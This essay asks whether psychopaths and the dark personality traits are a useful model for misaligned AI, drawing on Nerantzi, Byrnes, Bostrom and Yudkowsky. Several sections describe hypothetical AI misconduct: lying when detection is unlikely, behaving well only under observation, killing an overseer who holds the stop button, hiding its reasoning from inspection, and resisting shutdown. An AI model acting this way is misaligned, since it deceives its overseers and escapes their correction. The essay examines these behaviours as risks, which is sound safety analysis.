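# Psychopaths and other human moral extremes as a model for misaligned AI

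## What psychopathy, the dark traits and goal misalignment are

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence often picture it as a clever, persuasive psychopath, indifferent to those it harms. The press uses the same comparison. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, lists headlines such as "What can psychopaths teach us about AI?" and observes that the articles hardly ever explain what the analogy means. The analogy raises the serious question of whether we can learn from the worst humans what to expect from an AI with the wrong goals. The answer depends on which humans we mean and what counts as an AI having wrong goals, and researchers have fairly exact terms for both.

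### Psychopathy and its measurement

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that combines callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial behavior. The standard test for it in prisons and forensic hospitals is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare developed. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads the institutional files and then rates 20 items. Each item scores 0 if absent, 1 if present to some degree and 2 if clearly present, so totals range from 0 to 40. The publisher's page for the test, MHS's *HARE PCL-R*, allows 90 to 120 minutes for the interview and another hour for the records.

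*A meta-analysis of childhood maltreatment in relation to psychopathic traits* opens with the case of a 35-year-old violent offender in a secure hospital who scored 38, near the top of the scale. He assaulted and cheated on several partners, embezzled from an employer, takes pride in manipulating others and regrets none of it. The average score for German-speaking male prisoners is about 18, according to *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, a pilot study of 35 men.

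The usual cut-off score for calling someone a psychopath is 30 in the United States and 25 in Europe. One of those 35 men reached 30 and four more scored between 25 and 29, so the group had one psychopath by the American cut-off and five by the European one. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, with no abrupt change at either score. *Relations of Distinct Psychopathic Personality Traits with Anxiety and Fear* cites evidence that psychopathic traits follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) in the general population.

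The items also fall into groups. Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, sort 18 of the 20 into four facets, which pair up into two broader factors:

| Factor | Facet | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1: callous and manipulative traits | Interpersonal | Superficial charm; grandiosity; pathological lying; manipulation and deceit |
| | Affective | Lack of remorse or guilt; shallow emotion; lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility |
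| Factor 2: impulsive and antisocial conduct | Lifestyle | Proneness to boredom; impulsivity; irresponsibility; living off others; no realistic long-term goals |
| | Antisocial | Poor control of behaviour; early conduct problems; juvenile delinquency; revoked conditional release; varied criminal record |

The two remaining items, promiscuity and a string of short marriages, belong to neither factor but count toward the total.

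A thoroughly callous and manipulative person who plans ahead and stays out of trouble does not count as a psychopath by this instrument's total score. Full marks on all eight Factor 1 items give 16 points, and the two unattached items could add 4 more, for a total of 20. This person would still need at least 5 points for impulsive or antisocial conduct to reach the European cut-off, and at least 10 to reach the American one.

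The factors are also distinct in practice. *Comparison between the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised and the Comprehensive Assessment of Psychopathic Personality* found a correlation of 0.46 between them among Spanish inmates, where 1 would mean that they always rise together and 0 that they are unrelated. Once researchers adjust for this overlap, higher Factor 1 scores are associated with less distress, fear and anger, while higher Factor 2 scores are associated with more. *Personality disorders and violence* reports that some psychologists have concluded that the total score should not be used as a diagnosis, and that some forensic psychiatrists doubt that psychopathy is a valid condition.

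Factor 1 matters most for the comparison with AI. Nerantzi likens AI systems to the "subclinical" or "successful" psychopath, who lacks empathy and remorse but is rational and strategic rather than erratic. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, regard this profile as probably more dangerous than a high score on both factors, since people with good impulse control can avoid detection and rise to power. That is a judgement, and the prison data cannot settle it. *Pharmacotherapy of Primary Impulsive Aggression in Violent Criminal Offenders* reports that studies disagree about which factor better predicts violence. Violence among convicted men is also a poor measure of the harm a careful person could do in a position of power.

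### Questionnaires and the other dark traits

Outside prisons, researchers seldom have files to read, so they rely mostly on people's reports about themselves. The Short Dark Triad, a widely used questionnaire, has 27 statements, nine for each of three traits, and respondents mark how far they agree with each on a five-point scale. It takes a few minutes and needs no assessor, so surveys can reach thousands of people, but the researcher has only the respondent's own account. Scores on such questionnaires agree only moderately with PCL-R ratings, and they agree least on Factor 1, the part that matters most here.

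The wording of the statements explains some of the gap. *Screening for Dark Personalities*, by Paulhus, Buckels, Trapnell and Jones, extended the questionnaire into the 28-item Short Dark Tetrad. *Short Dark Tetrad*, by Dębski, Pałczyński and colleagues (2026), prints all the statements beside their Polish translation. The seven for psychopathy concern fights, trouble with the law, defiance of authority, danger, revenge and loss of control. A typical one is "I tend to dive in, then ask questions later." None mentions remorse or pity, so a high score indicates recklessness more directly than coldness. The scale's developers also caution that such brief measures cannot replace clinical ones.

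The other two traits in the triad are Machiavellianism and narcissism. Machiavellianism is the cynical, strategic use of other people for one's own ends. Machiavellians and psychopaths both manipulate people, but Machiavellians plan ahead, build alliances and protect their reputations, while the typical psychopath pursues immediate rewards. Narcissism combines self-importance, entitlement and a readiness to exploit others, and narcissists mainly seek admiration.

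The dark tetrad adds sadism, the enjoyment of causing or watching others' suffering, to the dark triad. This adds a motive that the triad lacks. A sadistic thief wants the victim to be upset, while a thief who is only callous does not care how the victim feels. This distinction is harder to measure with a questionnaire than to define. The Short Dark Tetrad leaves out statements about physically hurting people because, in testing, the answers tracked psychopathy as well as sadism. It instead uses milder statements about violent films and sports, and about cruel remarks.

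People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others. Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler ran three online surveys covering nine of these traits and more than 2,500 people, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*. From the overlap between the traits, they extracted a common core, the Dark Factor or D. The psychologist Charles Spearman made a parallel inference about a century ago, when he noticed that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test usually do well on others and inferred a general factor of intelligence, known as *g*.

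D is the tendency to pursue one's own interests at others' expense, together with beliefs that justify doing so. The definition is intentionally broad. It covers people who ignore the harm, accept it as a consequence or cause it deliberately. The interests may be money, power or pleasure, and *Post-truth epistemic beliefs rooted in the Dark Factor of Personality* adds that a perceived gain, such as feeling superior to someone, is enough. Any belief can serve as the justification if it lets the person think the act was acceptable.

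*On the (number of) aversive traits it takes* (Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig, 2023) estimated this core, D, from 16 traits in 1,676 adults, and then again from each of 63,002 smaller combinations of those traits. Among combinations of six or more traits, 99% gave estimates that correlated above 0.93 with the full version, so the choice of traits hardly mattered. The dark triad and the dark tetrad each correlated with it at only 0.85, arguably because their narcissism scale also measures self-admiration, much of which has little to do with harming anyone. D does not fully account for the separate traits, however. In Dębski and colleagues' sample of 931 Polish adults, the best-fitting statistical model had four distinct traits as well as a common core.

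Like *g*, D summarises how people differ from one another. It does not show that a single mechanism produces every dark trait, and traits that correlate in humans might not occur together in a mind with a different origin.

### Two kinds of empathy

Descriptions of psychopaths usually include a lack of empathy, but the word covers two abilities, and a person can have one without the other. Suppose a customer's bank card fails at a busy till. The shop assistant may use cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another person feels or thinks, to recognise that she is embarrassed and would rather the queue did not hear. If the assistant also winces on her behalf, that is affective empathy, which means being moved by what another person feels. An assistant with only cognitive empathy could exploit her embarrassment by choosing that moment to offer her an expensive store credit card. Nerantzi,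 following a common scheme in psychology, also includes a motivational component, the wish to help.

The psychopath's deficit is mainly affective. Althaus and Baumann point out that some psychopaths read other people extremely well, and that autistic people tend to have less of certain forms of empathy but are no more malevolent than average, so "no empathy" is a poor definition of bad character. Hauser and colleagues review experiments in which people with strong psychopathic traits took another's perspective about as well as other people when the task explicitly required it, but considerably worse when it did not. They seem to have cognitive empathy but to use it only when it helps with the task at hand.

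### What it means for an AI to have the wrong goals

A goal-misaligned AI competently pursues aims that its makers did not intend and would reject. An aim here is an outcome the system steers toward, changing its methods when something blocks the way, whether or not it has feelings or conscious wishes. Suppose a company trains a customer-service system on satisfaction ratings because it wants customers' problems solved. The system might come to aim at the ratings themselves, and raise them by flattering customers or not mentioning a fee. A more capable version would do this better. Misalignment therefore differs from incompetence, which more capability tends to fix. It also differs from misuse, where the system does what a malicious user asks. The system in this example has a slightly wrong target, without malice or human indifference.

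Most leading AI systems are built on language models, which developers train in stages. In the first stage, called pretraining, a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) is trained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, most of it written by people. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the real continuations slightly more probable. To predict well, the network must learn how all sorts of people write, reason and behave, from nurses to swindlers, and it becomes able to continue a text in almost any of their voices. Developers then turn the network into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and reinforcing the kinds of replies that human or model judges prefer. They also set it tasks in programming or mathematics, where software can check the result, and reinforce whatever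 approach succeeds. Pretraining moves the model toward human patterns because it trains the model to imitate human text. Reinforcement does not do this by itself. Human judges favor some human patterns, but automatic checks reinforce any approach that passes, even if no person would have used it. People disagree about how humanlike a misaligned AI would be largely because they disagree about how much of its character comes from each stage.

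### Three uses of a comparison

A reference class is a group of known cases used to predict an unknown one. An insurer can use the record of similar houses to estimate the chance that a house it has never seen will burn down, and the estimate is more reliable the more similar the houses are. People who treat psychopaths, or the worst humans generally, as a guide to misaligned AI are proposing them as a reference class, and they do so for different purposes.

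Some people use the comparison to predict a misaligned AI's motives, including what it would pursue and whether it would treat the suffering of others as something to avoid, as irrelevant or as a goal. Others want to predict its behaviour, such as whether it would lie, charm its overseers or wait until nobody was watching. A third purpose is to borrow the methods that clinicians and prisons use to detect and treat dangerous people.

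A class can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Nerantzi holds that psychopaths and AI systems both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, but for different reasons. A psychopath is a sentient human who could in principle have such feelings and does not, while for AI there is not enough evidence of any sentience in which feelings could arise. If that is right, the two might behave alike, yet a therapy that works on a stunted emotional response would have nothing to act on in an AI. A method can also carry over when motives differ. The PCL-R assessor checks the interviewee's claims against the files, a precaution that makes sense with any subject that may lie. Most of the checklist applies less well to an AI, which can be glib or deceitful but has no juvenile record or marriages.

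The evidence on humans also has a gap, because psychologists using the PCL-R have most closely studied prisoners and forensic patients. Althaus and Baumann argue that the disciplined, strategic type that Nerantzi compares with AI has little reason to see a therapist and a good chance of never facing a court, so this research may miss such people.

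## The case that misaligned AI would resemble a psychopath

Some researchers expect a capable AI with the wrong goals to resemble the careful, strategic kind of psychopath who stays out of prison. It would understand people well and plan competently, but it would not care about their welfare for its own sake. One argument for this is that AI systems lack feelings. Another is based on how any extremely capable system would have to work, and it would hold even if the system had feelings.

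### Reason without moral emotions

Nerantzi calls both psychopaths and AI agents "amoral calculators" because they lack moral emotions but have intact instrumental rationality, the ability to choose suitable means to an end.

Psychological research suggests that much ordinary decency depends on moral emotions, since people help others partly out of compassion and refrain from harming them partly to avoid guilt. Someone without these emotions can still learn the words for them. Jack Henry Abbott, a repeat offender diagnosed with psychopathy, wrote from prison that he knew a whole range of emotions only from words, reading and his imagination. Similarly, a customer-service chatbot can detect anger in a message and reply soothingly. It can identify the emotion, as cognitive empathy requires, but Nerantzi holds that the chatbot cannot share it.

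The rationality comes from the standard way of designing AI agents, in which engineers specify a goal and the system selects the action with the best expected outcome. This procedure doesn't rule out actions for being cruel or illegal. An agent whose goal is to win a chess game would blackmail its opponent if that gave it the best chance of winning. Economists assume much the same of *homo economicus*, their idealized self-interested individual, and several writers have noticed that he resembles a successful psychopath.

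Nerantzi does not mean that AI systems are literally psychopaths. Their sentience is in doubt, and they pursue their goals without being able to reconsider them as a person can. The difference in goals matters more than Nerantzi allows. A psychopath's interests are recognizable, such as money, status and excitement, whereas an AI's "interest" is whatever objective its designers or its training gave it. Their shared rationality suggests how such an AI would pursue a goal but gives little idea of what the goal would be.

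Nerantzi tries to narrow the gap in sentience between psychopaths and misaligned AI by citing a study which found that psychopaths tolerate more pain than other people, and that this insensitivity is linked to indifference to the pain of others. Perhaps psychopaths and misaligned AI are both callous partly because they feel little or no pain themselves. The parallel is loose, though, because a psychopath with a high pain threshold still knows what pain is.

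Psychopaths and AIs also differ in how they make decisions. Elliott, a patient of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, was a businessman until a brain tumor and the surgery to remove it damaged his frontal lobes and left him emotionally numb. He then took foolish risks and could hardly choose a time for a doctor's appointment, because no option felt better to him than any other. Humans apparently need emotions to make decisions, so a successful psychopath must have kept many of them and lost mainly the moral ones. An AI can be decisive without any feelings, because it can rank its options by a computed score. The two may still act alike.

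Nerantzi focuses mainly on the law. Courts generally hold psychopaths responsible for their crimes, while most legal scholars reject criminal responsibility for AI, partly because it has no moral emotions. Nerantzi points out that anyone who gives this reason should also reconsider how the law treats psychopaths. An AI that cannot suffer has no reason to dread punishment, but it might still respond to a penalty that sets back its goal, much as a company responds to a fine.

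### Why great competence might bring ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes (2026), a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, reaches a more alarming conclusion without relying on feelings. He expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, to lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its aims, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies, unless researchers first invent techniques that nobody has today.

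Byrnes uses the word "sociopath" informally. To explain it, he imagines an elderly woman snowed in with her dying daughter, where nobody will ever learn what she did. He thinks that more than 90% of people in her place would try to make the daughter feel comfortable and loved, while a ruthless sociopath would do so only if it brought some advantage. He does not apply the word to people who are kind to their friends and cruel to their enemies. The sociopath he describes has something close to an extreme form of the callous and manipulative traits in Factor 1 of the PCL-R, without the impulsiveness in Factor 2.

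The argument begins with the premise that impressive achievements need an explanation. Nearly every possible sequence of actions would fail to found an innovative company and run it for years, or to invent a new branch of science. If an AI does either, something must have steered it toward the rare sequences that succeed. Byrnes knows of only two methods that are powerful enough in practice to do this.

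One way to build an AI system is to train it to predict what a skilled person would do next, then have it do that. Most people are not ruthless, so a system that imitates them is mostly not ruthless either.

The other method is a search for desired outcomes. The system has some preference about the future and finds actions that will bring it about. It may do this by planning ahead with a model of the world, or by reinforcement learning, in which actions that lead to success become more likely. A system of this kind is a consequentialist agent, one that picks whatever actions best bring about the outcomes it wants. (The moral theory called consequentialism is a separate matter.)

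Search is ruthless by default because it ranks actions only by whether they work. In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, an interview with Byrnes, Liron Shapira describes a toy example from the investor Jaan Tallinn. A simulated robot has to push boxes to a finish line while a human holds a remote control with a stop button. A simple search through the possible routes finds that the robot scores highest by running the human over, because nobody is then left to stop it. The programmer did not have to make the robot hostile to humans for this to happen.

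Adding rules against bad behavior does not easily solve the problem. Byrnes thinks that a search process turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", because overseers can penalize only the lies they detect. Suppose a lie gains the system 1 point, but it loses 10 points if the lie is detected. If the chance of detection is *p*, lying changes its score by 1 − 10*p* points on average, which is a gain whenever *p* is below 10%. A more capable system can find ways to lower *p*. Most people also feel some discomfort when they lie, even if no one finds out, but this calculation includes no such discomfort. Well-intentioned goals have a similar weakness. A system that maximizes the probability that a person is happy might forcibly drug them.

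Humans also learn from rewards, as when a child burns a hand on a stove, and plan ahead, as when a cook puts on oven mitts, yet most of them care about at least some other people. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system, which make friendship and approval rewarding in themselves. On this view, a psychopath is roughly a human planner with weak social rewards, which makes the comparison with AI natural. Engineers do not yet know how to write a reward that would do for an AI what these instincts do for people. Byrnes is working on this problem and thinks it probably has a solution, though he concedes that making a kind human might require a human body and a childhood among other people.

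### Why Byrnes exempts today's language models

Byrnes does not think that current chatbots are ruthless sociopaths. He believes they get nearly all their abilities from pretraining, which is imitation, and he told Shapira that developers then add a little outcome-seeking through reinforcement learning.

Part of Byrnes's evidence is a study of models trained by reinforcement to solve problems with checkable answers. The answers these models gave on the first attempt were usually ones the original model would have found within about a thousand attempts. Reinforcement had therefore raised the chance of success by a factor of about a thousand, which is ten doublings, or 10 bits of information. A network of random numbers might have one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of writing the same answer, so raising its chance to certainty takes about 332 doublings. By this measure, pretraining accounts for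 most of the improvement. However, Byrnes admits that he does not work at an AI company and that outside researchers may not know the latest methods.

Byrnes thinks developers will not stick with imitation, even if it makes language models fairly safe, because he believes it cannot produce superintelligence. Humans have had much the same brains since 30,000 BC, and in that time they invented writing, science and industry without any outside instruction. Byrnes does not think today's language models could do the same, even if millions of them were sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years.

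His reason is that he doubts a model could rely on written notes to use its discoveries. Linear algebra, for example, consists of dozens of interlocking concepts, and a model that had never met any of them in training would struggle to use them all from a written summary. To build on a new field, Byrnes argues, the model would have to keep adjusting its weights. It would have no human examples to imitate, so it would need some rule for deciding which new ideas to keep. Its errors would accumulate if it kept whatever seemed right, and keeping whatever led to good results would mean searching for outcomes again.

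This leaves two possibilities. Language models may remain imitators, and some other kind of AI will eventually overtake them using search. Or developers may find a way to push language models much further, and in doing so turn them into consequentialist agents. Byrnes thinks the first is more likely, but he expects a ruthless superintelligence either way.

### Could an imitator of humans acquire goals and stay decent?

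Several commenters on Byrnes's essay argued that he had overlooked a middle case, in which a language model starts from a human-like character and learns to pursue outcomes. Such a model might behave like a good scientist or entrepreneur, who is ambitious and effective but will not do certain things. One commenter thought this was more than 50% likely if developers keep training the model's character as its abilities grow, but was somewhat less confident about superintelligence.

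Byrnes replied that long periods of independent learning would dilute the original character. As a model generates more of its own training material, the human share of everything it has learned shrinks toward zero. The commenter answered that developers could keep adding character training. If one tenth of all new training rewarded honesty and kindness, for example, that share would never shrink. People also interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, and a model might similarly check what it learns against its own character.

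This answers the worry about dilution, but detection remains a problem. A person or another AI has to judge whether the model was honest during its character training. If the model can predict the judge well enough, it can pass without being honest. Much therefore depends on whether the model's character is good before it can fool the judge.

Other readers doubted that imitation and search are the only options. People often revise their beliefs because something surprised them, which is not imitation and does not look like a ruthless search for outcomes. Another suggestion was to have a model think for a very long time, select its best and most decent work, and train it on that. Byrnes objected that some mistakes would survive each selection and compound over repeated rounds, eventually making the model less capable. Otherwise, he argues against a third method mainly by saying that he would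 have heard of it if it were promising, which is reasonable evidence about current research but weak evidence about what people may invent.

A commenter also raised a technical objection. A planning system scores its internal summary of a situation, *z*, rather than the situation itself. Training could attach this score, *V*(*z*), to concepts such as obedience or keeping promises, and the system would then look for obedient plans. The commenter acknowledged that a wide enough search will find plans that score high on obedience only because of a flaw in the scoring. But any planner that works in the real world has to learn not to be misled by flaws in its own model, and the same skill might make its social goals more reliable.

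The longest dispute was about evolution. One reader argued that our ancestors had to convince one another that they were good allies, and that the easiest way to do this was to actually care about others. A person who only pretended to love friends and family would have to keep track of both their real and pretended feelings, and would sooner or later reveal the pretence. AI developers can apply the same pressure with better tools, because they can watch everything a model does, test it in artificial situations and examine its internal activity.

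Byrnes replied that a clever and ruthless agent can imitate kindness whenever it is useful. He also thinks keeping two stories straight is easy, since people do it whenever they discuss both the plot of a television series and the lives of its actors. He suspects lying exhausts us mainly because it troubles us emotionally. He expects that examining a model's internal activity would reveal deception but not eliminate it, because developers who trained against what they found would be teaching the model to hide its thoughts.

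If overseers get better at detecting deception as fast as AI systems get better at deceiving, honesty may remain the easier policy, as the reader believes it was for our ancestors. Byrnes expects the overseers to fall behind. We cannot settle this by looking at human evolution, because our ancestors were judging others about as intelligent as themselves.

### What the mathematics of autumn 2026 changes

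Byrnes wrote in February 2026 that language models which rely on imitation would never get "way beyond the human-created training data". This was plausible given the record at the time. That year, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) could still sort AI's advances in mathematics into counterexamples, which a machine can find by searching many possibilities, and new uses of known techniques.

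In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) attributes the results to an unreleased internal model. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture concerns problems in which many constraints must hold at once. Roughly, the conjecture is that such a problem can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is enough.

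Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years. She wrote that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of representing information that proofs in this field use as a building block. It was neither of the two codes she might have expected, and she called it "alien craziness". The proof comes with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify line by line. Later that month, OpenAI announced that its models had also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). Computer scientists had long relied on this hypothesis, which states that certain logic problems take exponentially longer to solve as they grow.

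These results are hard to reconcile with the broad claim in Byrnes's essay, at least if the model that produced them is a language model of the usual kind. His claim in the interview with Shapira was narrower. He allowed that a language model might arrive at an important new concept when all the ingredients were already available, but doubted that it could then absorb the concept, work with it for months and build further concepts on it. A single proof, however original, does not test whether a model can do that.

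So the scenario Byrnes thought more likely, in which language models stay close to what humans already know and another kind of AI overtakes them, has become much less plausible. Developers could still use search to push language models further. We would expect this to happen first in mathematics, because software can check the proofs.

Another possible explanation is that a model trained on the work of human mathematicians can go much further beyond them than Byrnes supposed. That would weaken the whole argument, because great ability would then not require a ruthless search for outcomes. The proofs alone do not show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would need to know how likely the model was to produce such ideas before any reinforcement.

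Even if search produced most of the system's results, the system may have been ruthless only in searching for proofs. Byrnes is happy for consequentialist AI to play chess or design computer chips, but he fears a system that searches in the same way through plans that involve people.

### Making AI vulnerable

Some neuroscientists and psychologists agree that AI risks behaving like a psychopath but see a different remedy. Christov-Moore and colleagues argued in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023) that an AI with cognitive empathy but no affective empathy is liable to behave antisocially. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes related work at the University of Southern California, where Damasio is a professor.

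Developers usually try to make AI empathetic by teaching it to predict people's emotions and respond suitably. The researchers point out that sociopaths learn to do the same, and that it hardly stops them from harming people. AI may have even less to restrain it, because a sociopath at least fears pain and death. Threatening an AI with shutdown is a poor substitute for these fears, since it might give the system a reason to avoid detection.

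Damasio and Kingson Man proposed in 2019 that engineers give machines something to lose. A robot would monitor internal variables that represent its "health" or "integrity" and act to keep them in balance, much as an animal keeps its temperature steady. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. Damasio wants the machine to plan as though any harm or benefit to others were happening to itself.

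The first part of the plan, giving a robot a stake in its own condition, is much easier than the second, making it care about other people. An engineer can do the first by giving the robot an internal variable to protect. Psychopaths have bodies that can suffer and die, but they do not care about other people because they lack the link between another person's pain and their own. The engineer would have to build that link. Byrnes's argument also applies here. A system that searches for ways to keep its variables in balance could avoid harming people, but it could also tamper with the measurement or avoid finding out about the harm. A machine that protects its own integrity has an additional reason to resist being switched off.

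The proposal is more promising if the machine already has concern for others. A machine whose condition worsened whenever someone else was harmed would have a reason to behave well when no one is watching. Current methods don't give it that reason, because they reward a convincing display of sympathy.

### What the position predicts

If this position is right, a misaligned AI would neither care about human suffering nor enjoy it. It would harm people when that helped it reach its goal, and otherwise leave them alone. It would also be patient. Neither Nerantzi nor Byrnes attributes to AI the traits behind the fights, boredom and reckless decisions that lead many psychopaths to prison.

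We should expect a misaligned AI to be considerate and apparently honest wherever overseers can check its behavior, and to break the rules where they cannot. This pattern would be harder to detect in a more capable system, because the system would be better at telling whether overseers could check. Byrnes predicts that if researchers found a reliable way to look for deceptive plans inside a superintelligence, they would find such plans, and that a replacement trained in the same way would have them too.

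Nerantzi's argument applies to any AI agent that pursues goals without moral emotions, including some already in use. Byrnes, by contrast, expects current language models to be mostly decent and ruthlessness to increase as search replaces imitation. He therefore told Shapira that the good behavior of a model such as Anthropic's Claude is no evidence about superintelligence. Later experiments that induce dark traits in language models help show how firmly that good behavior is fixed, but they do not directly test his main claim.

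This could make Byrnes's view difficult to refute before it is too late. When a reader asked what might change his mind, Byrnes described three results that would confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model entirely by reinforcement on checkable tasks, and the model was not psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a model stayed decent after so much reinforcement that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. And he might be confused if reinforcement began to yield answers that the original model had only about a one in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of producing, however cleverly researchers sampled from it. He added that confusion would not necessarily change his mind.

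## The case that a misaligned AI would be stranger than any human

A psychopath gets hungry, bored and angry, and he knows what an insult is. On one view, he is a human with one part missing or weakened, whereas an AI with the wrong goals need not have any of the parts that make up a human mind. People who hold this view can agree with Byrnes that such an AI would pursue its goals ruthlessly. They object to the comparison with psychopaths because it suggests that the goals would be familiar.

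Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), are the best-known advocates of this view. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the book's online supplement, they illustrate a common mistake with the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who had pictured a chess computer as a human player without the intuition. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue stunned him by offering a pawn in return for a long-term advantage. Deep Blue lacked intuition, but it found the move by searching through an enormous number of continuations. It also played well without any desire to win, whereas a human player who lost that desire would play badly.

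Someone who imagines a misaligned AI as a psychopath may be making the same mistake. They take a human, remove the compassion and guilt, and keep the pride, greed and grudges. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, reject the idea that AIs will turn on us in revenge for unpaid work, even though that idea would support their own fears. Vengefulness depends on particular circuits in the human brain, and a machine can be highly intelligent without them.

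Compassion may be just as specific to us. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that our ancestors learned to predict one another by using their own brains as models. The brain does not fully separate imagined feelings from real ones, so we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI has no toes and no nerves that signal pain, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI to a robot arm, which works without the blood that a human arm needs.

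### Variation within one species

The philosopher Aaron Sloman described the "space of possible minds" in 1984, as Yampolskiy (2014) recounts in *The Universe of Minds*. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, places all humans in a small cluster within that space. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us because we judge them against the range of human personalities, but we might not be able to tell their brains apart if we saw them side by side. Bostrom admits that differences that look small can have large effects, and the difference between a psychopath's brain and a kind person's may be one of them.

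*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an evolutionary reason for the similarity. If a mental ability needs six genes working together, and each is present in 10% of the population, the chance that one person has all six is 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or one in a million. The genes would hardly ever help anyone, so natural selection would barely favor them. Complex abilities therefore have to develop one gene at a time, with each gene becoming nearly universal before another that depends on it can spread, so almost everyone has the same complex machinery. Yudkowsky allows for some differences between the sexes, and for single mutations that disable a whole system. On this account, a psychopath could have a broken or weak version of some human motive, but not an elaborate motive that nobody else has.

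Several readers thought this too strict. One pointed out that a gene can spread when its partner is present in only 20% of people, provided it does no harm in the others. Some types do well while they are rare, so natural selection can keep them in a population indefinitely. If psychopaths were such a type, thriving as long as most people were trusting, "one part missing" would describe them poorly, though they would still share nearly all of their brain design with their victims.

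Studies of humans therefore reveal little about how far other kinds of minds could differ. Suppose we gave every possible mind a score for how much it cares about others. Statisticians can divide the variance of these scores, which measures how widely they spread, into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each design + variance between the averages of different designs

A survey of humans, however large, covers only one design of mind. It helps to estimate how much humans differ from one another, but not how far a different kind of mind could be from every human. Even a PCL-R score of 38 sets no upper limit on that distance.

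It sets no lower limit either, and the number of possible minds does not supply one. Yudkowsky points out that a trillion bits of information could specify about 2<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup> different minds, so any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. This is a good reason to distrust claims about what every intelligent being would do, but it does not make a strange AI probable, because developers do not pick minds at random.

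The word "sociopath" is also hard to apply outside our species. In one online discussion, a participant asked whether an AI that followed strict moral rules and imitated empathy without having any would be a sociopath. The person who had described this AI answered that it makes little sense to apply a distinction between kinds of people to arbitrary agents. The label is useful for people because callousness in humans tends to come with other dark traits, but in an AI it might come with scrupulous honesty, or with traits that no human has.

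### Intelligence without human goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. If this is right, even a highly intelligent mind might not come to want sensible things. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position on one of two orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes does not determine its position on the other.

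Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality. To show that it is compatible with very odd goals, he borrows an imaginary man from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he does not care at all about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. We may call him irrational, but he could still be excellent at arranging his life so that he suffered only on Tuesdays.

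Some philosophers believe that anyone who understands a moral truth is motivated to act on it. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that if they are right, many combinations of high intelligence and bad goals are impossible. Bostrom replies that an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths. His reply works only if a mind can become a superb planner without that faculty.

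The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends the narrower claim that people who could build a human-level AI could give it any of an extremely broad range of goals. Neither version predicts which goals an actual AI will have. Bostrom adds that it would be easier to build an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay than one with humanlike values. That is plausible if programmers write the goal themselves, because counting is easy to define and human values are not. It is less clear for language models, whose goals emerge from training on human text.

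### What a callous person wants

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some things are useful for almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals will tend to seek them. His examples include staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Selfish people also want several of these things.

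The resemblance is only partial. An AI that maximizes the number of paperclips, a standard example of an arbitrary goal, would share a callous person's desires only where they helped it make more paperclips, since by definition it wants nothing else for its own sake.

| What a callous person wants | Its use to an AI that maximizes paperclips |
|---|---|
| Survival | Great, but a copy with the same goal would do just as well |
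| Status and admiration | Some, while people control resources or could switch the AI off |
| Comfort | None, beyond keeping its hardware working |
| Sex | None, except perhaps as a way to manipulate people |
| Revenge | None for past wrongs, though a reputation for retaliation might deter interference |

The desire to survive is the closest match between the AI and a human. A person usually wants to go on living for its own sake, while the AI wants to survive so that paperclips keep getting made. Bostrom argues that because software can be copied, an AI may have a stronger reason to protect its goal than to protect any particular machine it runs on. It might therefore accept being shut down if a copy with the same goal could take over, whereas a psychopath would be unlikely to accept death because someone with the same ambitions could replace him.

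An AI could adopt something like a real desire for revenge for strategic reasons. Bostrom notes that an agent may need others to trust its commitments, and that it could earn this trust by rewriting itself to value keeping its word as an end in itself, then letting others verify the change. An AI that had threatened to retaliate could rewrite itself in the same way, so that it wanted to carry out the threat.

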